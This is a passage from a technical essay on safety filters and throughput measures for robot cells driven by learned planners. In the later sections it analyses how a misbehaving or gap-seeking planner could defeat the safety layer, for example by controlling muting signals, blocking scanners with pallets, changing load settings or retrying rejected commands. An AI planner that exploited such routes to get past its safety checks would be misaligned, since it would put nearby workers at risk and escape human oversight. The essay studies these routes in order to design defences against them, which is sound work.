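The trial would also have to be large. Suppose that 27% of cells with ordinary stops have at least one defeat during the year, roughly the share in DGUV's survey, and that the new settings halve that share. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 140 cells in each group, before any reduction from matching. If the share fell only to 20%, it would need about 575 per group. Counting repeated defeats would reduce the number of cells needed, but one determined operator could then account for much of the total.

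The Fraunhofer researchers struggled to recruit two companies, so such a trial is unlikely to find enough volunteers. The German accident insurers could fill it more easily. Apfeld and colleagues suggested that insurers offer companies incentives to buy machines that are easier to work with. If an insurer subsidized the new settings but could fund only half of the applicants in the first year, it could choose that half by lot and compare the rates of bypass in the two halves.

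## What a safeguard guarantees when the planner misbehaves

Suppose nobody has bypassed anything in the palletizing cell. The scanner works, its field is large enough, and a learned planner chooses the arm's movements. The planner then commands a full-speed swing towards a worker. The safety layer is meant to make such a command harmless by guaranteeing that, whatever the planner commands, the arm will have stopped before a person can reach it.

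*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) proves a claim of this kind for an arm controlled by a program that learns by trial and error. The proof covers even the random actions the program takes early in training. It doesn't rule out all contact, since a person can still walk into a stationary arm. It also doesn't guarantee any output, since an arm that never moved would satisfy it.

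A speed limit alone guarantees less. The final draft of ISO 10218 Part 2 treated contact below 250 millimetres per second as safe, but according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, heavy robots exceed the permitted contact forces even at that speed.

### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* is software between the planner and the motors that checks each command before the arm carries it out. It passes the command if the arm could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with braking. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters, which all rely on a *backup manoeuvre*, a movement that ends somewhere safe. For an arm, this is usually a full stop along its current path. The *safe set* contains every situation from which the backup manoeuvre would end before the arm could hit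 anyone.

With one person and one arm, a situation consists of the gap d and the arm's speed v towards the person. For the arm in the earlier example, the separation formula requires a gap of

D(v) = 0.52 + 0.52v + 0.1v²

The safe set therefore contains every situation with d ≥ D(v), and every situation in which the arm stands still. The filter passes a command if

d − 1.6Δt − s ≥ D(v′)

Here Δt is the time until the next check, s is how far the command would move the arm towards the person in that time, and v′ is the speed the arm would then have. The left side is the smallest gap that could remain at the next check if the person walks towards the arm.

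Suppose the worker is 1.4 metres away, the arm is moving towards them at 0.8 metres per second, and the filter checks every 0.1 seconds. The table shows three commands the planner might send.

| Command | Speed at next check | Smallest gap at next check | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 0.8 m/s | 1.16 m | 1.00 m | Pass |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.0 m/s | 1.15 m | 1.14 m | Pass |
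| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 1.3 m/s | 1.14 m | 1.37 m | Brake |

If the filter passed the third command and braked only at the next check, the arm could be moving at about 0.6 metres per second when it hit a hand that the worker was holding out 0.2 metres in front of them. The command would have done no harm in the 0.1 seconds it lasted. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can make a later failure impossible to prevent.

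The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is in the safe set, and every command that passes the check keeps it in that set. If a command fails the check, the arm can still brake in time. This argument assumes nothing about the planner, so the planner needn't know the rules. In Pupa and colleagues' system, the planning layer ignores the safety regulations, and the layer below enforces them.

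The filter also has to run faster than the planner. In Thumm and Althoff's example, the planner chooses a new target about 5 times a second, while the filter checks the movement about 250 times a second, so a person who steps in before the planner's next decision still triggers a stop.

Some filters look for the nearest safe command instead of just rejecting an unsafe one. In the example above, this would cut the third command's acceleration from 5 to about 2.1 metres per second squared. The backup also doesn't have to be a stop. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to an F-16 jet, which can't stop in mid-air, and blends the pilot's commands with a backup controller's as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe set. The mathematics is the same whether a human or an AI gives the commands.

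### Six premises

The argument holds only if all motion passes through the safety layer, the layer detects every person, its braking model fits the real load, people move no faster than assumed, and the planner can't change the layer's settings or inputs. It covers only harm from contact with the moving robot.

A cell contains moving parts that the arm's safety layer may not control, such as the conveyor, the gripper or a second robot. Even the arm may be only partly covered. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. If it finds no command that satisfies its constraints, it carries out the planner's original command and logs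 the failure. To guarantee a stop, it would have to brake instead.

The test used objects the robot should leave alone, such as a glass, not people. In simulation, the filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The improvement is large, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on collisions, and Agarwal calls it an empirical result. The mathematics guarantees separation if the object is fixed, the measurements are exact and the filter acts continuously, but the system he built met none of these conditions.

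The same filter shows how detection can fail. It updates the object's position only every fifth control step (0.25 seconds). The test objects moved at 50 millimetres per second, so they covered about 1 centimetre between updates. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 40 centimetres. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that guarantees for continuous control don't automatically carry over to a system that acts in steps or with a delay. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a language model steer a mobile robot and stops the robot if no safe plan exists. However, the proof assumes that obstacles don't move and that the robot senses all of them instantly.

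The guarantee in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and moving obstacles, provided the cameras never make an obstacle look smaller than it is. The filter raised the share of simulated runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The other 8.8% still had collisions, so the proof about the filter does not guarantee that a robot running it will avoid them.

The planner can make the filter's braking model wrong because it chooses what the arm picks up. Suppose the filter assumes a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but the planner has gripped a load so heavy that the arm manages only 2.5. The arm is moving at 2.0 metres per second when a worker starts walking towards it from 1.96 metres away, exactly the gap the filter requires at that speed. The filter orders a stop, but 0.6 seconds later the arm hits the worker at 1.0 metre per second, even though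 no setting has changed and every command has passed the check.

Laboratory figures can hide this. Svarny and colleagues calculated their arm's stopping time from a deceleration they had set, 1.5 radians per second squared, so the time is right only if the motors can achieve that deceleration with the load in the gripper. *Physical AI* recommends monitors that compare predicted with measured motion and check that sensor data is up to date. Such a monitor could detect that an arm is heavier than its settings specify, but this helps only if it happens before the arm is moving fast.

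Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of a person's body moves faster than 2.0 metres per second, while *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, which builds on their filter, assumes 1.6. Both cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The planner could also cause someone to move faster than assumed, for example by making the arm drop a box that the person lunges to catch.

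The fifth premise is that the planner can't change the safety settings. It fails if the planner runs on a computer that can also change the payload value, select an operating mode or load a new protective field. Integrators may well set up this connection for convenience, so that the planner can send the safety layer an update when it picks up a tool. The new clauses on cybersecurity and remote control that IDEC lists are relevant here. But a planner can also change what the sensors report without any access to the software. If it puts down a pallet between the scanner and the aisle, the scanner can no longer detect people behind the pallet.

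Sharing hardware is a milder version of the same problem. Agarwal ran the filter and the VLA model on different parts of one laptop processor, so a crash could stop both. This is why a factory's safety controller is a separate computer.

### Harms outside the bound

The sixth premise is different, because even a filter that works perfectly promises only that the moving arm won't hit anyone.

A load that leaves the gripper is the most obvious exception. If the gripper opens 1.5 metres above the floor while the arm swings at 2.0 metres per second, the box falls for 0.55 seconds and lands 1.1 metres further on. It would land at the feet of a worker who was 1.96 metres away when the gripper opened and walking towards the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues extend their guarantee to whatever the robot is holding, but only while the object stays rigidly fixed to the gripper. A hard protective stop can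 shake a load loose, in which case the backup manoeuvre causes the harm.

A stationary tool can also injure someone. Under the guarantee, a person can still walk into an arm at rest, which is acceptable if the arm holds a cardboard box but not if it holds a knife or a nozzle at 200 degrees. An integrator can have the safety layer switch off the heater along with the arm, but the nozzle stays hot for minutes.

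Other harms involve no dangerous movement. A laboratory robot can release chlorine gas by pouring acid into bleach, even if it moves slowly, with nobody near, and stays within every limit. A robot that skips a bolt in a car seat may injure someone a year later in another country. *Human-AI Safety* gives an example without a robot, in which an AI system should specify a microwave-safe bowl when it gives advice. The harm there would come from a person following the advice.

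Filters for such harms exist in research. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes one that uses a learned model to predict the results of the robot's actions and steers the robot away from bad ones. It can protect only against outcomes the model can predict, so the model has to learn from some examples of failures. The theory is rigorous, but the working version has no formal assurance, because each of its learned parts can be wrong. For a hazardous mixture, keeping the two chemicals out of the robot's reach is probably better.

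### Three kinds of misbehaving planner

The induction argument applies equally to every planner, but its premises are never perfectly true, and how often they fail at a dangerous moment depends on why the planner misbehaves.

Suppose people enter the cell 50,000 times a year, the scanner misses one entry in 10,000, and the planner commands a dangerous movement during one entry in 100. If the planner errs at random, a dangerous movement coincides with a missed entry about once in 20 years.

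A planner with a systematic error makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up. If a person half hidden by a pallet confuses both the scanner and the planner's camera, every entry the scanner misses may coincide with a dangerous movement, which would mean five a year. Learned planners are prone to such errors. Hafez and colleagues note that a language model may misread an ambiguous instruction or fail to recognize a hazard that was missing from its training data. They also cite research in which small deliberate changes to the inputs of robots controlled by language models made them perform noticeably worse.

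*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident in San Francisco in which a driverless taxi's software misclassified the situation. So the planner pulled the car over instead of keeping it where it was, dragging a pedestrian along the street. A separate safety layer helps against this kind of error only if it doesn't rely on the same perception.

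The third possibility is a planner that seeks out gaps in the scanner's coverage, which it could do without intending harm. A planner that learns to maximize output might find that the arm runs faster when pallets stand in certain places, because the scanner then stops it less often. If this raises the share of missed entries from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and the planner moves the arm at full speed during each of them, the five dangerous coincidences a year become 50. The scanner's failure rate, measured under ordinary conditions, would then no longer predict the risk.

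| Premise | Errs at random | Wrong in a systematic way | Seeks the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motion passes through the safety layer | Little threat | If its usual task involves an uncovered device | Could favour uncovered devices |
| The layer detects every person | Only by coincidence | If both fail in the same situations | Could create blind spots |
| The braking model fits the load | An occasional wrong grip | If it always misjudges weight | Could carry heavy loads under a light setting |
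| People move no faster than assumed | Little threat | If its movements regularly startle people | Could learn movements that make people hurry away |
| Settings and inputs are out of reach | Needs access and an unlucky command | Needs access and a wrong routine | Any access is a threat |
| The harm is contact with the moving robot | An occasional dropped box | The same wrong mixture every time | Any harm the layer doesn't measure |

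The entries in the last column are possibilities rather than factory observations. None of the filter studies above tested its system against a planner that was trying to get past the filter. Thumm and Althoff's program comes closest, since it learned while the filter was running, but it was rewarded for reaching a target and had no access to the filter's inputs.

If a planner errs at random, the integrator mainly has to make the safety equipment reliable. If its errors are systematic, the safety layer also needs different sensors from the planner's. If the planner might look for gaps in the safeguard, the safety layer needs to be physically separate from it, with no connection through which the planner could change a setting. The planner also needs to have no way to rearrange the cell so that the safety sensors can't see people.

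### Why more motion need not mean a weaker bound

A filter can let the arm move more without weakening its safety guarantee. If the gripper is empty and the arm can brake twice as hard, a filter that uses this information can allow a higher speed at the same distance and still guarantee a stop before contact. Without it, the filter's safe set was too small because it excluded situations that were safe. The guarantee still holds as long as the new braking figure is correct.

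Kim and colleagues compare filters by when they leave the planner's command unchanged. They show that one filter, *gatekeeper*, leaves the command unchanged whenever an older method, model predictive shielding, would, and sometimes when the older method would intervene. They also show that each filter keeps its own guarantee. The older method checks only whether the arm could follow the planner until the next check and then brake. Gatekeeper also checks whether the arm could follow the planner for longer and brake later.

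Braking later can be safer. Suppose the arm moves directly away from a person at 2.0 metres per second, and the person, 0.3 metres behind, follows at 1.6. If the arm braked after 0.1 seconds, the person would be 0.18 metres away when it stopped, which is less than the minimum of 0.2. If it braked 0.4 seconds later, the gap would be 0.34 metres when it stopped and would never fall below 0.3. The older method would reject the planner's command, and gatekeeper would accept it.

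This works only if the filter receives the planner's movements for the next half second. VLA models make that easier because they typically issue movements in batches. The model in Agarwal's test returned ten at a time, enough for half a second. The filter would have to hold the arm to the batch it had checked, or check again whenever the planner revised it.

Other filters allow more motion by replacing a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) lets a robot infer what the people around it are likely to do, and suggests falling back on a conservative filter when the inference is poor. Its guarantee, like that of the forecasts of human movement discussed earlier, is statistical and may fail if the robot's own behaviour changes how people act. In that case the guarantee depends on the planner, which can make the stated probability wrong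 without sending any command that the filter would reject.

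## Which throughput measures weaken that guarantee

The guarantee is that the arm will have stopped before a person can reach it, whatever the planner commands. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which such a guarantee holds for every possible planner, including a hostile one that sees the result of each check before it acts. The planner must have no route to the motors except through the check, every movement the check permits must be safe, and the fallback must be verified. Under these conditions, a worse planner triggers the fallback more often but doesn't raise the limit on risk.

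A throughput measure that suspends the safety check, or feeds it a signal the planner can influence, may let a misbehaving planner get past the check. The guarantee still holds if the measure only gives the safety layer better information.

### Slowing by degrees

Graded speed scaling keeps the bound if the gap between person and arm is always at least the distance required for the arm's current speed, including while the arm is slowing down.

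The warning field weakens the guarantee because the safety layer gives the ordinary controller a set time there to slow the arm. If that time is 0.5 seconds and a faulty planner keeps commanding 2.0 metres per second, the arm and a worker walking towards it close the gap by 1.8 metres before the safety layer orders a stop. The stop needs another 1.96 metres, so the warning field would have to begin 3.76 metres away. An integrator who trusts the ordinary controller to slow the arm would put the edge at 2.68 metres, and the arm would hit the worker.

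Some research systems only make violations of the separation distance rarer. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes an arm that software pushes away from people's hands, as if by springs and dampers, and reports how long the arm spent inside that distance under different settings. Any time above zero means the guarantee sometimes failed. The study also assumed that people approach at 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace was small. At the usual 1.6 metres per second, the required distance would have been 18 centimetres longer.

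Resizing the protective field from recorded traffic, as Bajrami and colleagues did, doesn't touch the bound, since every field they considered satisfied the formula.

### Allowing contact

Power and force limiting lets a moving arm touch people and guarantees only that the contact won't injure them. The planner has more influence over this guarantee than over a guarantee of no contact, because the risk of injury depends on what the arm is holding and what is nearby.

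If an arm pushes with 140 newtons through a flat contact of one square centimetre, the pressure is 140 newtons per square centimetre. If it pushes equally hard through the edge of a metal strip with a tenth of that area, the pressure is 1,400. A planner can therefore break the pressure limit by picking up the strip, without moving the arm faster or pushing harder. It can also break the limit by placing a pallet where a hand could be trapped against it, because the permitted speed is much lower for a trapped hand. If the safety layer still uses the higher speed because the space was open when the integrator measured it, a touch that was permitted before would now crush the hand.

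The limits also apply to each contact separately, so a planner that has misunderstood its task could bump the same worker every ten seconds without exceeding them.

### Restarting without a human look

An automatic restart begins with the arm at rest, which is a safe state, so the argument for the bound still holds as long as the sensors detect everyone. If they miss someone, software can't compensate. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies here. If the sensors give identical readings for an empty cell and for a cell with a worker hidden behind a pallet, a system that restarts in 95% of the empty cases must also restart in at least 95% of the cases with a hidden worker. A person who walks around the cell and looks has information that the sensors lack.

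Automatic restart also lets the planner try again. Wan and colleagues consider a check that wrongly passes an unsafe command 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe command gets through is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the planner isn't hostile, because such software normally retries after a rejection.

These figures don't apply directly to a laser scanner. A scanner that compares a measured distance with a fixed field returns the same result every time if nobody has moved, so repeated restarts add no risk. But people do move, and if a worker behind a pallet is out of the scanner's view at one restart in 20, independently each time, ten restarts again give a 40% chance that the arm starts at least once while the worker is hidden.

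Automatic restart lets the arm resume without anyone watching, whereas a person doing a manual reset may notice that the arm has headed for the same worker three times in a row and call a technician.

### Muting signals that the planner controls

Muting is the measure most open to exploitation by a misbehaving planner because it switches a safeguard off by design. Wan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a check is skipped whenever the planner reports high confidence. A planner that always reports high confidence can therefore always bypass the check.

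The usual defence against people who trick the muting sensors is the mute enable signal, which ABB's online manual says should come from process control "to avoid manipulation". This helps against a worker with a cardboard box, but a learned planner that runs the process would control the enable signal itself.

The planner would still have to trigger two muting sensors. According to ABB, these don't have to be fail-safe and can be as simple as push buttons or proximity switches. A planner that directs the conveyor can trigger them with a real pallet, and one that directs the arm may be able to trigger them with a box. This is dangerous whenever the load is too narrow to fill the opening.

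Time limits on muting help less than they seem to. ABB's function allows a limit as high as 120 minutes. It also works in both directions and can't detect the pallet's direction, so a conveyor that moves one pallet back and forth could mute the curtain repeatedly, with a new time limit each time.

The second edition of IEC 62046, which replaced the 2018 edition in July 2026, updates the muting requirements. Its contents list includes examples of a muting time limit that a conveyor signal controls. If the planner controls when the conveyor pauses, it may also control how long the curtain stays muted.

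Blanking is less exposed to a misbehaving planner. It becomes a problem only if the planner can switch between blanking patterns, for instance when it changes tools. The same is true of scanners that switch between several stored fields, a function the new edition also covers.

### Forecasts of people who react to the robot

A learned forecast inside the safety function loses its guarantee if the planner's own motion changes how people move. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a margin wide enough for any planner, recording how people move, and then shrinking the margin. Before each planner update, they add to the margin the furthest that the update could shift people's paths. If the recorded margin is 0.2 metres and an update could shift people by another 0.2, the arm in the earlier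 example could move at 1.2 metres per second beside a worker 1.0 metre away, compared with 1.6 without the correction and 0.8 with no forecast.

The correction assumes that a small change in the robot's motion changes people's movements by at most a proportionally small amount, which is false when someone startles. By the paper's formula, the correction also needs about 600 recorded runs after every planner update for a 95% margin that holds with 95% confidence, and would need about 150 million for a 99.99% margin.

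The planner can also learn to exploit the forecast or the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained behind a safety filter learn to "cooperate with the filter", choosing movements that avoid unnecessary overrides. A factory would want this if the filter is right, but the same training may also reward the planner for unsafe movements that the filter misses.

### Weighing a weaker bound against a bypassed one

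A permissive safeguard that sometimes fails may still protect more people than a strict one that workers have disabled. Let p be the share of cells in which people have defeated a strict safeguard, and q the share in which they have defeated a permissive one. Let e be the share of the time in which a permissive safeguard that nobody has touched fails to hold the arm to its bound. If the strict safeguard always works when intact, the comparison is between

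p and q + (1 − q)e

With illustrative values of p = 0.27, q = 0.15 and e = 0.02, the strict design leaves people exposed in 27% of cases and the permissive one in 16.7%. The two are equal when

e = (p − q)/(1 − q) = 0.12/0.85 ≈ 0.14

So the permissive safeguard could fail for about 68 minutes of an eight-hour shift before it became the worse choice. At e = 0.02, it would fail for about 10 minutes.

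The 0.27 is DGUV's estimate for machines of all kinds. Nobody has measured q for any of these designs, and the 0.15 is a guess. If the permissive design lowered the rate of defeat only to 0.25, the break-even e would drop below 0.03.

The formula also mixes units, because p and q are fractions of cells while e is a fraction of time. Of DGUV's 27 percentage points, 10 are permanent defeats and the other 17 last only for particular jobs. If those jobs take a tenth of the time, the strict design leaves people exposed about 12% of the time. Reducing q in the same proportion gives 6.5%, and the break-even e is then about 0.06.

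People may also enter more often when the robot is easier to work with. With the original values, the permissive design loses its advantage once they enter 1.6 times as often.

### A planner that picks its moment

An average over time is the right measure only if the planner's dangerous movements are unrelated to when the safeguard fails, which is roughly true for a planner that errs at random. For other planners, e has to be the share of dangerous movements that happen while the safeguard isn't working. The table keeps q at 0.15 and assumes that the gap is open 2% of the time, except in the last row.

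| Dangerous movements and the gap | e | Exposed, permissive design | Exposed, strict design |
|---|---|---|---|
| They coincide by chance | 0.02 | 17% | 27% |
| They coincide seven times as often as by chance | 0.14 | 27% | 27% |
| 30% of them fall in the gap | 0.30 | 41% | 27% |
| The planner can open the gap itself | 1 | 100% | 27% |

The problem in the third row can arise without a scheming planner. A planner that has learned to work fast whenever nothing slows it down would move at full speed while the light curtain was muted, and might well concentrate its most dangerous movements in that period.

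In the last row, the permissive design loses its advantage. Every cell where people left the safeguard alone is still exposed, because the planner can mute the curtain and then swing the arm. If the planner can do this in only some of the cells, their share replaces e and the break-even is again 14%, so one exploitable muting system in every seven cells would cancel the benefit of fewer defeats.

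The table overstates the safety of the strict design too. A planner that stacks pallets can block a scanner's view in either kind of cell, and if it can do that everywhere, both designs are exposed all the time. In that case, what the planner can reach may matter more than how permissive the safeguard is.

### Design rules and what they cost

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on large AI models, recommends that the model only propose goals and plans, which independent software then checks, and that it have access to as few tools as possible. In a robot cell, this means the planner must not produce any signal that suspends a safeguard. A separate controller should run the conveyor and send the muting enable, and sensors that measure the load's outline should confirm that a pallet is there. The extra hardware costs money, and the planner can no longer call for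 pallets out of turn. If 5 of the 100 pallets in a shift arrive when the separate controller hasn't sent the enable, the curtain stops the robot for each of them. At 20 seconds a stop, the cell loses under two minutes.

The planner also shouldn't be able to change any safety setting, including the load, the active field and the operating mode. Keeping the load setting from the planner reduces throughput the most, because a safety layer that always assumes the heaviest box slows the arm even when its gripper is empty. A safety-rated scale in the wrist would recover the lost speed, but the integrator would have to buy it and prove its reliability.

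Under any learned component there should be a fixed layer that assumes the worst case. Near people, this gives up most of what a forecast could gain, but the loss can be smaller elsewhere. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave a mobile robot several verified backup controllers and let the software switch between them to suit the situation, which widened the range in which the unverified controller could act. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. In a factory cell, the information about the situation would again have to come from a source the planner can't write to.

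*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a planner trained behind a filter can still reach the best performance that the safety constraint allows. The unavoidable loss in performance from training behind a fixed layer therefore depends on how cautious the constraint is.

Wan and colleagues conclude that engineers can retrain or replace the planner without a new safety argument, provided they don't change the check, the state estimate or the fallback. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a software change can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer hadn't planned it, it increases a risk, and the machine then needs protective devices that require changes to its safety control system. A new planner behind an unchanged safety layer should seldom meet that definition, unless it introduces a new hazard such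 as a cutting tool.

Automatic restarts need a limit. If every tenth one required a button press, the example cell, with 200 stops a shift, would need 20 manual resets. At 16 extra seconds each, they would add about 5 minutes to the 13 it loses anyway, compared with 67 minutes lost under manual reset alone. The safety controller could also require a reset when the same planned movement has caused three stops in a row, since a faulty planner tends to repeat the same movement, while passers-by interrupt whichever one is under way.

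Finally, the cell should log defeated safeguards and some of the filter's checks. A filter that checks 250 times a second makes 7.2 million checks in a shift, so the log should keep only commands that the filter blocked or that came within, say, 5% of the speed limit. Someone has to read the log, and workers may suspect that it is there to watch them. The number of blocked commands may fall because the planner has learned to keep its distance from people, or because it has learned to come close in ways the filter doesn't detect. An independent camera that records how close the arm came to people could show which.

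### Does any loosening invite more?

Many safety engineers would distrust all of this. A line on the floor that stops the robot is easy to explain and inspect. Once the rule has conditions, people argue about them, and the pressure to keep production running always gives them a reason to relax another. The muting limit goes from 10 seconds to 10 minutes. The assumed walking speed falls from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, as in the study with the virtual springs. Somebody connects the planner to the field settings to save a technician's time. Each step looks reasonable, and none obviously breaks the guarantee on its own.

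The worry is fair, but strict safeguards also loosen when workers bypass them, for example by taping a switch, with no record or risk assessment. Official changes, by contrast, seem hard to make, as Bajrami and colleagues found with their smaller fields. The EU Regulation also requires designers to limit the need for operators to intervene, so reducing interruptions is itself a safety aim.

The reply works for measures that keep the separation distance, because an engineer can check each new setting against the same formula. It doesn't work for muting in a cell where the planner runs the conveyor. In that cell, the integrator should leave the curtain active and accept losing 33 minutes a shift at 100 pallets, until a separate controller supplies the muting signals.
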